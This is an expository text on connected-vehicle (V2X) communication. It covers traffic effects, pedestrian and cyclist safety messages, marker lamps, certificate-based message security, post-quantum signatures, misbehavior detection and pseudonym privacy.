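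Signal-speed advice requires only a car that receives data from the traffic signal. For example, a car might be 300 meters from a red light that will turn green in 25 seconds. At 50 km/h it arrives after about 22 seconds and has to stop, but at 43 km/h it arrives as the light changes and can keep moving. Mohammed Almannaa and colleagues tested this on a closed road in Virginia and reported in 2019 that a car saved more fuel when it adjusted its speed automatically than when the driver was given speed advice. Cars behind the one adjusting its speed can benefit too, though a slow approach can also block a turning lane. The mobile network can deliver the data because a delay of a second matters little. Audi began offering signal countdowns over the mobile network in Las Vegas in 2016 and later added speed advice.

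Some benefits of automation don't need V2X. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Autonomous Vehicle Routing* (Saifullah and Palmer, 2025) describes an experiment in which Raphael Stern and colleagues had more than 20 cars drive around a circular track. Stop-and-go waves formed in the human-driven traffic without any obstacle. When a single automated car held a steadier speed and let the gap ahead absorb the fluctuations, the waves faded and fuel use fell by up to about 40%, although the car exchanged no messages with the others.

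A circular track has no lane changes or entry ramps. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville with 100 cars. Amaury Hayat and colleagues later reported that just one controlled car in one of four lanes had made the speeds around it more even. Data from farther ahead could let such a car slow down earlier, but the basic effect depends on how the car drives.

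More communication can make traffic worse. Saifullah and Palmer simulated vehicles that sent each other reports of blocked junctions and rerouted. When the vehicles kept no record of earlier blockages, they drove in loops between them, and average travel time rose by up to 682%. When they stored and shared this information, average travel time was 76% lower than without stored records. The model was a simplified network in which extra traffic did not slow anyone down, so the exact figures would not carry over to a city. The delays came from how the vehicles used correct information, and a common message format cannot prevent that.

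### When more capacity attracts more traffic

A gain in capacity may not shorten journeys for long, because when a road becomes faster, some people make extra trips, travel at busier times or move farther from work. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner, 2011) found that the distance driven in American metropolitan areas rises roughly in proportion to the length of their interstate highway lanes. If shorter gaps had the same effect as new lanes, the 15% gain from equipping half the fleet would eventually increase traffic by about 15%, and much of the delay would return.

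The extra trips still benefit the people who make them. The objection is strongest against forecasts that count every additional vehicle per hour as time saved. It is weaker against smoother driving, which saves fuel on each kilometer even if the road fills up again. No country yet has enough cooperative vehicles to measure whether capacity from shorter gaps attracts as much traffic as new lanes do. A city that wants the time savings to last could charge for driving at busy hours, which would reduce congestion with or without V2X.

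## Including pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists

There are three ways to protect a cyclist hidden behind a van. She can carry a transmitter, a sensor on a vehicle or beside the road can detect her and report her presence, or the automated car can use visual signals to show that it is driving itself and whether it will stop.

Sensor reports can cover the most people, because the person at risk needs no equipment. Vehicles and roadside units can already send these reports as collective perception messages. *Vision-based Pedestrian Alert Safety System (PASS) for Signalized Intersections* (2019) describes a variant in which a camera at the junction produces the messages that a pedestrian's own device would send. But few junctions have sensors, and sensors need a clear view, so they can miss a person whose own transmitter would reveal them.

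### What a pedestrian's or cyclist's device sends

ETSI (2023) defines the European message, the VAM (vulnerable road user awareness message), in TS 103 300-3. Every VAM gives position, speed and heading. No more than once every two seconds, the device adds the road user's type and rough size. Optional fields can show that the person is on a sidewalk, that a cyclist has stopped pedaling, or where the person will probably be over the next ten seconds. A pedestrian's phone can also report that its owner is typing or on a call, but only if the owner has agreed.

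A device sends at most ten messages a second and normally at least one every five seconds. Between these limits, it sends a message when its position, speed or direction changes by the same amount that would trigger one from a car. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes 2.9 seconds to cover the 4 meters needed to trigger a message, and a car at 50 km/h travels 40 meters in that time. If a pedestrian standing at the curb steps into the road, the change in speed triggers a message almost at once, provided her device measures it promptly.

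Another trigger is a vehicle that comes too close. The recommended threshold is roughly the distance the person could travel in five seconds. At walking pace that is 7 meters, which a car at 50 km/h covers in half a second, so this trigger often occurs too late for the car to stop.

The American counterpart is the personal safety message (PSM). SAE International's *Vulnerable Road User Safety Message Minimum Performance Requirements* (J2945/9, 2017) recommends how devices should send the PSM, and SAE's message dictionary defines its fields.

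| | VAM (Europe) | PSM (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended senders | Pedestrians, cyclists, some animals | Pedestrians, cyclists, public safety staff |
| Groups | Outline and number of members | Radius and one of three size ranges |
| Children | Height class | Optional code for small stature |
| Disabilities | Code for wheelchair users | Optional codes for vision, hearing, movement and cognition |
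| Radio | ITS-G5 or LTE-V2X | DSRC |

ETSI counts blind people and children as pedestrians, but the VAM has no code for either, and it lists wheelchair users under cyclists. The American codes are more useful for a traffic signal that could give a slow walker more time. But they also let anyone with a receiver learn that the person crossing is blind, which is a good reason to keep them optional.

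The American message standard, J2945/9, specifies DSRC, which the United States is phasing out. According to *SAE VRU Standards Development*, a page from GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks international vehicle rules, SAE has paused its newer project on PSM communications because of limited spectrum and problems with market adoption. SAE plans to publish its work on roadside detection of pedestrians in August 2026. In Europe, ETSI's *Conformance test specifications for Vulnerable Road Users (VRU) awareness service* (2025) gives manufacturers a common way to test their devices.

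### Groups and silent devices

A crowd at a crossing could fill the radio channel, so ETSI lets devices form a cluster in which one leader sends for everyone. Clustering is optional, though ETSI recommends it for pedestrians. It works like this:

1. A device that receives messages from three to five others within 3 to 5 meters, and finds no cluster to join, can start one.
2. Another device can join if it is equally close and its speed differs from the leader's by less than 5%. It announces this for three seconds and then stops sending.
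3. If the leader's messages don't account for the new member within half a second, the device starts sending again. It does the same if it receives nothing from the leader for two seconds.
4. A member that moves away from the group, or that a vehicle approaches too closely, leaves the cluster and sends its own messages.

A cluster has at most 20 members. The limit on speed differences between members is strict, since two people walking at 1.4 and 1.5 m/s differ by 7%. Losing the leader is riskier for cyclists than for pedestrians because cyclists travel farther before their own devices take over. If the leader's battery dies, this takes two seconds, in which a member cycling at 5 m/s travels 10 meters.

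The messages for joining and leaving a cluster use some of the airtime that clustering is supposed to save. *Non-Negotiated Implicit ETSI VAM Clustering* (Valle, Bleckert et al., 2026) proposes that devices instead work out from ordinary VAMs whether a neighbor already covers them. In simulations, this reduced channel load by about 20% compared with ETSI's method, and others could detect about the same share of people as without clustering.

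Members of a cluster are not the only people whose devices are silent. A device can comply with the European standard and send nothing in any of these situations:

- Its owner is in a building, bus or car.
- Its owner is in a pedestrian zone that the authorities have marked as low-risk.
- A nearby device has just reported almost the same position, speed and direction. With ETSI's example values, the device can then skip messages for up to 20 seconds.
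- A vehicle or roadside unit has just reported the owner.

Under the last rule, the cyclist's device may send nothing even though the car missed the other report. Leaving duplicates out of collective perception messages has the same weakness.

Devices also have to detect when their owners change roles, such as from passenger to pedestrian. A woman who gets off a bus and crosses behind it is at risk within seconds, but her phone may still be in passenger mode. A phone that stays in pedestrian mode in a car makes its owner look like a pedestrian moving at 50 km/h. ETSI leaves it to receivers to filter out such implausible data.

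### Phone positions and the width of a sidewalk

*Enhancing Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2020) reports that phone positions in real-world tests were uncertain by 3 to 10 meters. That is accurate enough to alert a driver that somebody is nearby, but not to determine whether the person is in the road, which collision avoidance requires. Errors can be larger between tall buildings. *SaferCross* (2018), which describes a phone-based warning system, reports a mean error of 12.9 meters.

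Many sidewalks are only about 2 meters wide. Suppose a man stands in the middle of one, and the error in his phone's position, measured across the street, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 meters. The phone would place him on the sidewalk 26% of the time, on the road side of the curb 37% of the time, and past the sidewalk's other edge, often inside a building, the remaining 37%. With a standard deviation of 1 meter, it would still place him on the road side of the curb 16% of the time.

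*Accurate Pedestrian Tracking in Urban Canyons* (2026) combined satellite positions with a map and data from a phone's motion sensors, which placed people on the correct sidewalk more often than satellite positions alone. The method treats buildings as impenetrable and assumes that people are unlikely to walk on the street outside crosswalks. The second assumption makes sense for navigation but could be dangerous for collision warnings, because if a child runs into the road between parked cars, the software may move her position back to the sidewalk. SaferCross carries a similar risk because it replaces positions that look wrong with estimates on a sidewalk.

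Better receivers avoid this problem. Corrections from regional satellite systems can reduce the error to 1 to 2 meters. More precise methods exist, but they are harder to use with a phone's small antenna. A bicycle has room for a better antenna. ITE (2023), an American transportation engineering body, lists on-board units for bicycles and the addition of confidence levels to the PSM among the areas ready for standardization.

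### False alarms and battery life

Inaccurate position data causes both missed and false warnings. *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018) simulated a system that warned of collisions through the mobile network. About 80% of the system's alerts about cars and pedestrians were false, meaning no collision followed. In half of these false alerts, the car and the pedestrian came within about 2 meters of each other, which still counted as dangerous in the study. However, cars routinely pass that close to people on the sidewalk in narrow streets.

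A false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as false. *Reducing Unnecessary Alerts in Pedestrian Protection Systems Based on P2V Communications* (2024) criticizes a design that alerts drivers to pedestrians on either sidewalk. Under that design's definition, an alert about someone safely across the street is correct, but it still distracts the driver. Even if only 1% of pedestrians triggered a needless alert, a driver who passes 100 pedestrians a day would get one every day, while most drivers never hit a pedestrian. After a few weeks, many drivers would probably ignore the alerts or switch them off.

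False alarms can make an automated car brake needlessly. If a message is imprecise, the car's software can instead slow the car slightly and devote more computing power to the area where the person might be.

Positioning and listening for messages drain a phone's battery much more than sending them. If a radio draws 1 watt for the half-millisecond it takes to send a message, sending one every 2.9 seconds averages 0.17 milliwatts. If continuous satellite positioning and an always-on receiver draw an extra 0.5 watts, an hour's walk uses 0.5 watt-hours, or about 2.6% of a typical 19 watt-hour phone battery. At 1.5 watts, it would use about 8%. These figures are illustrative, but the drain is probably tolerable for a commute and a nuisance for somebody outdoors all day with an old phone.

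Phones also generally lack a direct V2X radio. Unless the owner carries a second device with one, a phone app therefore has to use the mobile network, which has gaps in coverage and occasional long delays.

### Motorcycles are closer to cars

Motorcyclists are vulnerable road users, but their V2X equipment has more in common with a car's than with other vulnerable road users' equipment. A motorcycle can power a radio continuously and has room for a proper antenna. In Europe, it sends the same awareness messages as a car, with an optional extra part that identifies the type of motorcycle and can include its lean angle and the estimated probability that the rider is about to lose control. In the United States, under SAE International's J2945/1B (2023), a standard for motorcycles and heavier vehicles, motorcycles use the basic safety message. A car that can process other cars' messages can therefore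 also use a motorcycle's without software for a separate format.

If the rider also has a V2X phone, the car could receive two reports and register two road users in the same spot. ETSI lets the phone join a cluster with the motorcycle and stop sending messages, as long as the two stay within 1 to 2 meters of each other. If the rider falls off, the phone leaves the cluster and starts sending again, which could warn approaching drivers of a person lying in the road.

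India's draft V2X mandate includes two-wheelers, which make up about three quarters of the country's registered vehicles. If India equipped every other vehicle but no two-wheelers, about 25% of vehicles would have V2X, and both vehicles would have it in only about 6% of random encounters. However, a $100 unit would add 10% to the price of a $1,000 motorcycle, compared with 0.5% for a $20,000 car.

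### Lamps that show a car is driving itself

A marker lamp is a turquoise light that is on while an automated driving system is driving, so that people know not to expect eye contact or a wave from the person behind the wheel. SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025) gives guidelines for these lamps, and a task force under the UN's forum for vehicle regulations is drafting a regulation for them.

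GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarizes technical specifications that GTB, an expert group on vehicle lighting, submitted in June 2026. They require front and rear lamps on cars, buses, trucks and light four-wheeled vehicles. Front lamps would emit 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 at night. The lamps would switch on automatically, and drivers could not operate them manually. A September proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, is for a steady light and lists social acceptance, enforcement and the passage of emergency vehicles as reasons for having one.

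Governments still disagree on important points. When the task force presented its first draft to the UN working party on lighting, Japan wanted to finish it without delay, while the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about turquoise, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The task force's chair has proposed that the lamps light up only in countries that require them and stay off where they are illegal. Pedestrians could then not be sure that a person is driving when a car's lamps are off.

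The position of the lamps also affects who can see them. In October 2025, the working party's chair, France and Japan supported lamps visible from all directions, so that pedestrians as well as the police could see them. The task force chair later proposed requiring rear lamps but making side lamps optional on most vehicles. A rear lamp helps the driver behind, but someone waiting to cross sees the front or side of the car.

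In November 2026, China submitted a survey to the task force. It covered 4,865 people in 26 provinces, according to GlobalAutoRegs, whose summary omits how the organizers chose them. Of the respondents, 83.6% supported equipping automated vehicles with marker lamps, but 26.1% accepted a higher vehicle price. Asked how they react to an automated vehicle, 72.3% of pedestrians reported hesitating, 78.1% of cyclists agreed they would slow down, and 64.0% of drivers agreed they would change lanes to keep away.

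These answers show that people want to know when a car is driving itself, but not that the lamps make roads safer. Hesitating probably makes a pedestrian safer at the curb, but may not in the middle of the road. If most drivers did change lanes around every car with a lit lamp, the lamps could cause new conflicts. People may also become less cautious with familiarity. Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that pedestrians would step out more boldly once they learned that automated cars reliably yield. A lamp would show them which cars are automated.

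*ADS Marker Lamps* reports that Mercedes-Benz's own studies found high interest and positive feedback among its customers. These findings are weak evidence of how pedestrians would respond, since the people most affected by the lamps are outside the car.

### Displays that announce what the car will do

A marker lamp only shows who is driving. An external display also shows what the car will do, for example with the word "WALK" or a moving band of light when it yields. Such displays can help when they are accurate. Koen de Clercq and colleagues published a virtual-reality experiment in 2019 in which 28 participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. When a car was yielding, they felt safer with a display than without one.

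People are in danger if they rely on the display instead of watching the car. In a 2020 simulator study by Anees Ahamed Kaleefathullah, Natasha Merat and colleagues, 60 people each made 50 crossing decisions. In two of each person's trials, the display signaled that the car would yield, but the car kept going. The first time this happened, 35% of the participants walked into the road. Participants had already seen many correct signals by then, as people would after years of reliable displays.

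People may also manage without displays. In a 2016 study at Stanford, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume shaped like a car seat, so the car looked driverless. Most pedestrians crossed in front of it much as they would with an ordinary car. Clear braking from some distance away is also a signal, and unlike a display, it can't contradict the car's movement.

Even displays that never failed would have other problems. A pedestrian may see a "WALK" message meant for someone else, and the message does not show whether a second car in the next lane will stop. Young children may be unable to read it, and blind people cannot see it. If every manufacturer chose its own symbols, pedestrians would have to learn each set. Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* still showed an international standard for external displays as under development in February 2024. On present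 evidence, the better rule is for a car to brake early and visibly, and for any display to repeat what the car is already doing.

### Could people without a device be blamed?

Transmitters might protect those who carry them at the expense of those who don't. The objection runs as follows:

1. Carmakers will design automated cars to make use of messages from pedestrians and cyclists.
2. As devices spread, people will come to see carrying one as a normal precaution.
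3. After a crash, insurers and courts will then treat a missing or switched-off device as carelessness by the victim.
4. The people without working devices will disproportionately be children, poor people, and people with certain disabilities.
5. Responsibility will therefore move from those who bring the danger to those who are least able to avoid it.

The first premise is already partly true, since the VAM exists so that cars can use it. How far they will rely on it is uncertain, and phone positioning is currently too poor for a car to depend on. The second premise has a precedent in the 1920s, when American motoring interests popularized the term "jaywalker" and helped to shift blame for deaths onto pedestrians, as the historian Peter Norton described in *Fighting Traffic* (2008).

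ETSI's wording lends some support to the third premise. If a warning fails to appear, the specification makes it the responsibility of vulnerable road users "to detect the false negative situation or danger and avoid accidents". The specification is a technical document, not a traffic law, but a defense lawyer could quote it. The rules of contributory negligence determine whether a court would reduce a victim's compensation.

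The fourth premise is the hardest to dispute. Many young children have no phone, and a parked car can hide those 1.5 meters tall or less, as ETSI notes when it defines its size classes. A tag in a school bag would help, but a child can leave the bag at home, and parents may not want a tag to broadcast their child's position. People with little money are more likely to have old phones with weak batteries. Someone with dementia may forget to charge a device, and a person with limited use of their hands may struggle to operate it.

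A ban on transmitters could also harm vulnerable people. A blind pedestrian, for example, might gladly carry a device that gets her a longer green light. This is a reason to make devices available, but not to expect everyone to have one.

A stronger reply is to adopt two rules: nobody has to carry a device, and a car's software must never treat silence as evidence that the road is empty. A message could make the car slow down or look more carefully, but the lack of one could never let it drive faster. The European standard gives a technical reason for the second rule, because many devices that work correctly are silent. The second rule would remove some of the benefit, since a car could not speed up past a row of parked vans merely because nobody behind them was transmitting.

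The second rule is harder to enforce than to write. Driving software trained on streets where most pedestrians transmit may learn to give less weight to a faint camera image with no matching message, even though nobody programmed it to. Regulators could check for this by testing each car once with dummies that transmit and once with dummies that don't. The car should detect and avoid the dummies that don't transmit at least as well as an otherwise identical car without V2X would.

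Informal pressure to carry a transmitter could grow. For example, a school could require tags on class trips, or an insurer could offer discounts to cyclists who transmit. Road workers are a reasonable exception, because their employer can supply and maintain the devices and remains responsible for their safety. For everyone else, the objection is a good argument against requiring people to carry transmitters and against cars that depend on them. It is a much weaker argument against voluntary devices, provided the law prevents a missing device from counting against the person who was hit.

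## How a receiver knows that a message can be trusted

Before slowing down for a hidden cyclist that a van has reported, a car needs evidence that a genuine device sent the report and that the report is true. A digital signature provides evidence about the sender but not about whether the report is true.

Signatures use pairs of mathematically related keys. The sender signs with a private key that never leaves its device, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the message in transit, the check fails. A certificate is a short file, signed by an authority, that confirms who or what may use a particular public key.

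### From enrollment to revocation

IEEE 1609.2 defines the format of signed messages and certificates in the United States. Its European counterpart, ETSI TS 103 097, is a profile of the same standard. The van's report passes through the system like this:

1. **Enrollment.** The van's on-board unit receives an enrollment credential, a long-term certificate for approved devices. The unit uses it only to identify itself to the credential system and never broadcasts it.
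2. **Pseudonym certificates.** The unit requests a batch of short-lived certificates, which Europeans call authorization tickets. Each contains a public key, a validity period and the types of message the unit may send, but no name or number plate. The van's certificates would not let it claim priority as an ambulance.
3. **Signing.** The unit signs the report with the private key that belongs to its current pseudonym certificate. It attaches either the full certificate or an 8-byte digest that identifies it.
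4. **Verification.** The car's software checks the signature on the message, then the signature on the certificate, and so on up the chain to a root authority that it trusts. It also checks that the certificate is valid at this time and place and covers this type of message.
5. **Rotation.** The van switches to another pseudonym certificate from time to time, so that eavesdroppers cannot simply follow one identifier. It changes its network addresses at the same moment, as *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) explains, because an unchanged address would link the old certificate to the new one.
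6. **Revocation.** If the unit turns out to be faulty or stolen, the authorities stop issuing certificates to it and may tell other vehicles to ignore those it still has.

Digests save airtime but can delay verification. An American unit sends its full certificate with every fifth awareness message, or every half second. A car that comes into range just after a certificate is sent has to wait for the next one before it can verify the unit's messages. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7 meters in that time.

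### Two credential systems

The American and European systems both divide knowledge among several authorities to protect privacy. In Europe, the authority that knows the vehicle does not see its pseudonym certificates, and the authority that issues them does not learn which vehicle they are for. Benedikt Brecht and colleagues described the American design in 2018, the year in which the European Commission published an early version of the European certificate policy. The two differ mainly in how many certificates a vehicle holds and how the authorities remove a bad device:

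| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym certificates valid at once | About 20, replaced every week | Up to 100, each valid for up to a week |
| Supply a vehicle can store | Up to 3 years | Up to 3 months |
| Removal of a bad device | Revocation list, and no new certificates | No new certificates, and the old ones expire |
| Choice of trusted roots | No common policy as of July 2025 | One central list |

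Because devices in the American system hold a three-year supply of certificates, the system needs a revocation list. Listing every certificate separately would take about 3,000 entries per device, so the designers instead put a linkage value in each certificate, derived from a secret seed. Each week's seed is a hash of the previous one, sᵢ₊₁ = H(sᵢ), where H is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If the authorities publish the seed for week i, every receiver can compute the device's linkage values for that week and all later weeks, but nobody can work backward from the seed to identify the vehicle's earlier journeys. If the list contained 10,000 devices, a car would have to recognize 200,000 linkage values each week.

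The European system avoids the list, but a device that has just collected three months' worth of certificates could keep using them for that long. Blocking its current pseudonym does not help much because, as *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) points out, an attacker can switch to another. A device with 100 valid certificates could also carry out a Sybil attack, posing as 100 vehicles to simulate a traffic jam.

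### Identical radios, different roots

Suppose the van and the car have the same American radio and message format, but their makers buy certificates from different providers. The car discards the van's report, even though its signature is valid, unless the car's list of trusted roots includes the one used by the van's provider. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) uses this case to explain why North America needs a common certificate policy. If three providers of equal size did not recognize each other, equipped vehicles would discard each other's messages in two thirds of random encounters for this reason alone.

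Trusting every root would be worse, since a careless provider could issue certificates to anyone. 5GAA reports that American and Canadian providers have not agreed on criteria for secure operation that an outside auditor could check. Several have written their own policies, and the Canadian government sponsored a model policy that never became law. 5GAA has drafted a common policy that draws on these, the European policy and the rules web browsers use to decide which certificate authorities to trust.

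In Europe, a policy authority sets the rules for joining the central trust list, and a trust list manager keeps the list up to date. The system also enforces short-lived pseudonyms, according to *EU CCMS Security Policy*, a summary from ISO/TC 204, the international committee for transport standards. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the cost of setting up and managing the system at €6.26 million for 2017 to 2026. This excludes what carmakers and road authorities pay for certificates. The Commission's website for the trust list is still labelled a pilot.

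### What security costs in bytes and computing time

Signatures make short messages much longer. *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) breaks down a 139-byte American awareness message into 39 bytes of vehicle data, a 28-byte security wrapper, a 64-byte signature and an 8-byte digest. The message grows to 301 bytes when the full 170-byte certificate replaces the digest. Security adds an average of 132 bytes per message over a cycle of five messages, one of which carries the full certificate.

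Receivers also need enough computing power to verify signatures. If 200 vehicles in range each send ten messages a second, a car receives 2,000 signatures a second. On an ITS-G5 channel, congestion control would limit this to about 1,360, which leaves 0.74 milliseconds to verify each one. The car must also check every new certificate. Makers of V2X chips advertise 2,000 or more verifications a second, so dedicated hardware can roughly keep up. Verifying only messages that would change how the car drives, such as one from a vehicle on a collision course, takes less computing power. But an attacker could then flood the car with alarming messages to keep its verifier busy.

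### Preparing for quantum computers

Today's V2X signatures use ECDSA, a scheme based on elliptic curves. An attacker with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate a private key from the public key in a certificate, and then sign anything in the owner's name. Root authorities would be better targets than individual vehicles, because their keys stay in use for years, while a pseudonym certificate expires within about a week. With a root's private key, an attacker could create trusted certificates for any number of fake vehicles.

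The American standards institute NIST proposes deprecating the weaker forms of ECDSA after 2030 and disallowing all forms after 2035 (Yoshizawa, Abidin and colleagues, 2026, *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication*). A car sold today may still be on the road in 2041, when ECDSA would no longer be allowed.

The quantum-resistant replacements are much larger. Under the American radio profile, a message can have at most 2,481 bytes:

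| Signature scheme | Signature (bytes) | Message with digest (bytes) | Message with full certificate (bytes) | Fits the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 (current) | 64 | 139 | 301 | Yes |
| Falcon-512 | 666 | 741 | 1,735 | Yes, with the densest coding |
| Dilithium-2 | 2,420 | 2,495 | 3,904 | No |
| SPHINCS+ | 7,856 | 7,931 | 8,060 | No |

A Dilithium-2 message exceeds the size limit by 14 bytes even without the certificate. Falcon-512 fits but uses far more of the channel than ECDSA. Each one-millisecond slot has ten subchannels. An ECDSA message takes two with the densest coding, so five fit into a slot, or 5,000 a second. A Falcon message with a digest takes four, so only two fit, or 2,000 a second. At the peak, a receiver would therefore have fewer signatures to verify with Falcon, but only because it would receive fewer messages.

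Abrar and colleagues simulated both schemes at a city junction with traffic of 10 to 100 vehicles per kilometer. They required a roadside unit to receive 90% of messages. With a clear line of sight, ECDSA met this requirement at up to 30 vehicles per kilometer, but Falcon-512 did so only at 10. When buildings blocked the view, neither met it at any density. The simulation left out retransmissions and a method that the American profile requires for breaking up repeated collisions, so both schemes might do better in practice.

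Computing time depends on the signature scheme. Abrar and colleagues cite tests in which an automotive processor verified Falcon signatures fast enough for V2X, and conclude that airtime is the main constraint. But *Quantum-Seeded Distributed Post-Quantum Group Signatures for 5G V2X Communications* (2026) measured 11 milliseconds to verify one signature in a scheme called DGSP, which allows only about 90 a second. Large messages are also more likely to fail if the sender has to split them. If a warning takes three fragments and each has a 1% chance of being lost, the warning fails about 3% of the time (1 − 0.99³).

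Older cars cannot check new quantum-resistant signatures, so during the transition a vehicle may have to send both old and new ones. Yoshizawa and colleagues cite an earlier finding that channel capacity would fall by half once about 30% of vehicles did this, even with Falcon-512. They propose replacing the signature and public key with a compact mathematical proof that the sender has a valid signature. In their tests, this made messages over 95% smaller than sending the quantum-resistant data in full, and many of the schemes needed only milliseconds of extra computing. However, their design uses a proof system called Bulletproofs, which relies on a problem that quantum computers could also solve. An attacker with such a computer could presumably forge the proof, so the design would need a different proof system to protect against quantum attacks.

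### What a signature does not prove

A van with a faulty satellite receiver signs wrong positions just as validly as right ones. A thief who removes a genuine unit from a wrecked car can also feed it invented data. Receivers therefore have to check whether the content is plausible:

- **Consistency over time.** A van that reports 14 m/s should move 1.4 meters in a tenth of a second. A jump of 20 meters means that something is wrong.
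- **Consistency with the road.** Two vehicles cannot occupy the same space, and a car should not drive through a building.
- **Consistency with sensors.** If the camera has a clear view of a spot where a message places a van, it should detect one.

Each check detects some faults better than others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests several types of false data, including random positions, random speeds, delayed messages and true positions shifted by a fixed amount. Random positions fail the first check almost at once, but a van that always reports itself 3 meters too far to the left passes it because its reported movement is consistent. Only a comparison with a precise map, a sensor or other vehicles' reports can reveal the shift.

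A receiver that finds a problem can ignore the sender and report it to a misbehavior authority. The authority combines reports from many vehicles and decides whether to revoke the device. To do so, it has to find out which pseudonyms belong to the same device, which the system otherwise keeps secret. The European Union's directive also lets the Commission order immediate countermeasures for up to eight months in emergencies where false data endanger traffic across borders.

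### How often detectors accuse the wrong vehicle

Many studies test detectors on VeReMi, a public set of simulated messages. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) describes a version with 19 types of misbehavior, in which 30% of vehicles misbehave. The share in real traffic is presumably far smaller, so a detector that scores well on VeReMi could still flag mostly honest vehicles on the road. Suppose a detector flags 95% of misbehaving vehicles and 1% of honest ones. About 98% of the vehicles it flags are misbehaving if the overall share is 30%, but fewer than 1% are if the share is one in 10,000. *VeReMi* (2018), the paper that introduced the data, warns that the dataset's share of attackers does not generalize.

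*CATS* (2025) compares ways of filtering messages in simulations of Berlin and Boston. In one test, 2.5% of vehicles had a bad sensor and 2.5% were attackers. The paper's new method let through 257 times fewer bad messages than an older reputation system tuned to catch them, but it dropped three times as many good messages as the same system tuned to keep them. Because these ratios are relative to two different settings of the older system, they do not give the error rate a driver would experience.

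Honest vehicles can also look dishonest when the road changes. If a car warns of an obstacle that somebody then removes, the cars behind it will contradict the warning. In simulations for *SAFE* (2026), an existing trust system blacklisted up to 66.7% of the affected vehicles after a single event and 11 of 14 in a scenario with several events. The paper's correction reduced wrongful blacklisting in every scenario, but needed 2.3 to 5 times as many feedback entries. Given these error rates, a receiver's complaint should lead to an investigation rather than automatic revocation.

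### Braking on received data alone

*Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) simulated automatic braking for crossing vehicles that neither the driver nor the car's sensors could see in time. Braking 2 seconds before the predicted collision prevented every simulated crash, and braking 1.5 seconds before prevented about 99%. Waiting longer reduces needless braking, because the other driver may still stop, but the study left the frequency and consequences of false braking to future work.

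Whether a car should brake in response to a warning depends on the expected harm of each choice. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that braking would prevent, and h the harm from braking unnecessarily. Braking is better if pH > (1 − p)h, that is, if p > h / (h + H). If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false stop, the car should brake whenever p exceeds about 5%. This low threshold applies only after something has raised the alarm. A car that receives 1,360 messages a second gets 4.9 million in an hour, so if one in a million wrongly triggered hard braking, the car would brake hard unnecessarily about five times an hour.

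Carmakers assess such risks under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for vehicle electronics. For the most critical functions, it sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. A carmaker cannot show this for a stranger's van, because it did not choose the van's sensors or test its software. The demands on the sender therefore depend on how much the car relies on the message:

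| Use of received data | Example | Worst result if the data are false | What the sender must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | The car eases off and searches the area beside the van more closely | A short delay | A valid signature and plausible data |
| One input to fusion | A reported position supports a faint camera image | A wrong estimate, limited by the weight given to the message | Realistic error estimates, accurate time stamps and independent measurements |
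| Sole source | The car brakes hard for a vehicle that it cannot detect itself | A crash from behind | Known failure rates for sensors, software and clock, backed by independent tests |

Present standards support the first two uses better than the third. IEEE 1609.2 certificates can indicate how well a device protects its keys, but not how often its camera mistakes a signpost for a cyclist. Rules for senders can help with the third use. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Driving Trust, Interoperability and Progress of C-ITS for safety, ADAS & AD* describes triggering conditions, which define when and how a vehicle may send a hazard warning. These conditions make warnings from different brands more comparable, but a car that meets them can still have a faulty sensor.

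A car needs stronger evidence to refrain from braking than to brake. If its camera shows a faint shape and a van reports an empty road, relying on the van's message could kill a pedestrian. As with pedestrians' transmitters, received data alone should make a car more cautious but never less. Cooperative cruise control is a partial exception because the following car relies on messages from the car ahead to keep a shorter gap. Its designers have to show that the following car's own sensors and brakes can still prevent a crash if those messages stop or are false.

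### How well pseudonyms hide a journey

Awareness messages are not encrypted, because any road user nearby has to be able to read them. Anyone with a suitable receiver can therefore record where nearby vehicles are. Vehicles change their pseudonyms, which is supposed to prevent eavesdroppers from linking these records to trace a journey.

Under the European rule, a vehicle changes its pseudonym at irregular intervals. The first change comes at the start of a trip, the second after 800 to 1,500 meters, and the third after at least another 800 meters plus 2 to 6 minutes. The next change follows after 10 to 20 kilometers, and later ones follow every 25 to 35 kilometers. This schedule is meant to divide at least 95% of trips into three or more segments.

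Escher, Sontowski and colleagues tested this rule in *How well can your car be tracked*, using a simulation of a day's traffic in Luxembourg with 214,315 vehicles. About a fifth of the trips were too short for three pseudonym changes, so the rule did not achieve its aim. The simulated eavesdropper listened within 100 meters of up to 200 junctions and learned typical travel times between them. When it linked pseudonyms across the gaps between junctions using only positions and times, 12% of its links were correct, compared with 71% when it also used the length and width that vehicles broadcast. Of the 322,359 cars in the national register that the study used, 99 had a unique combination of length and width, so changing pseudonyms could not hide them.

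The eavesdropper followed more than 80% of the vehicles it observed from their first sighting to their last. This figure overstates its skill because, with 200 junctions, 41% of those vehicles never changed pseudonyms out of its sight and so required no guessing. It correctly linked 74% of trips with one hidden change and 63% of those with two. With only 50 junctions, the overall rate was higher, at 90%, because more vehicles appeared too briefly to make a hidden change.

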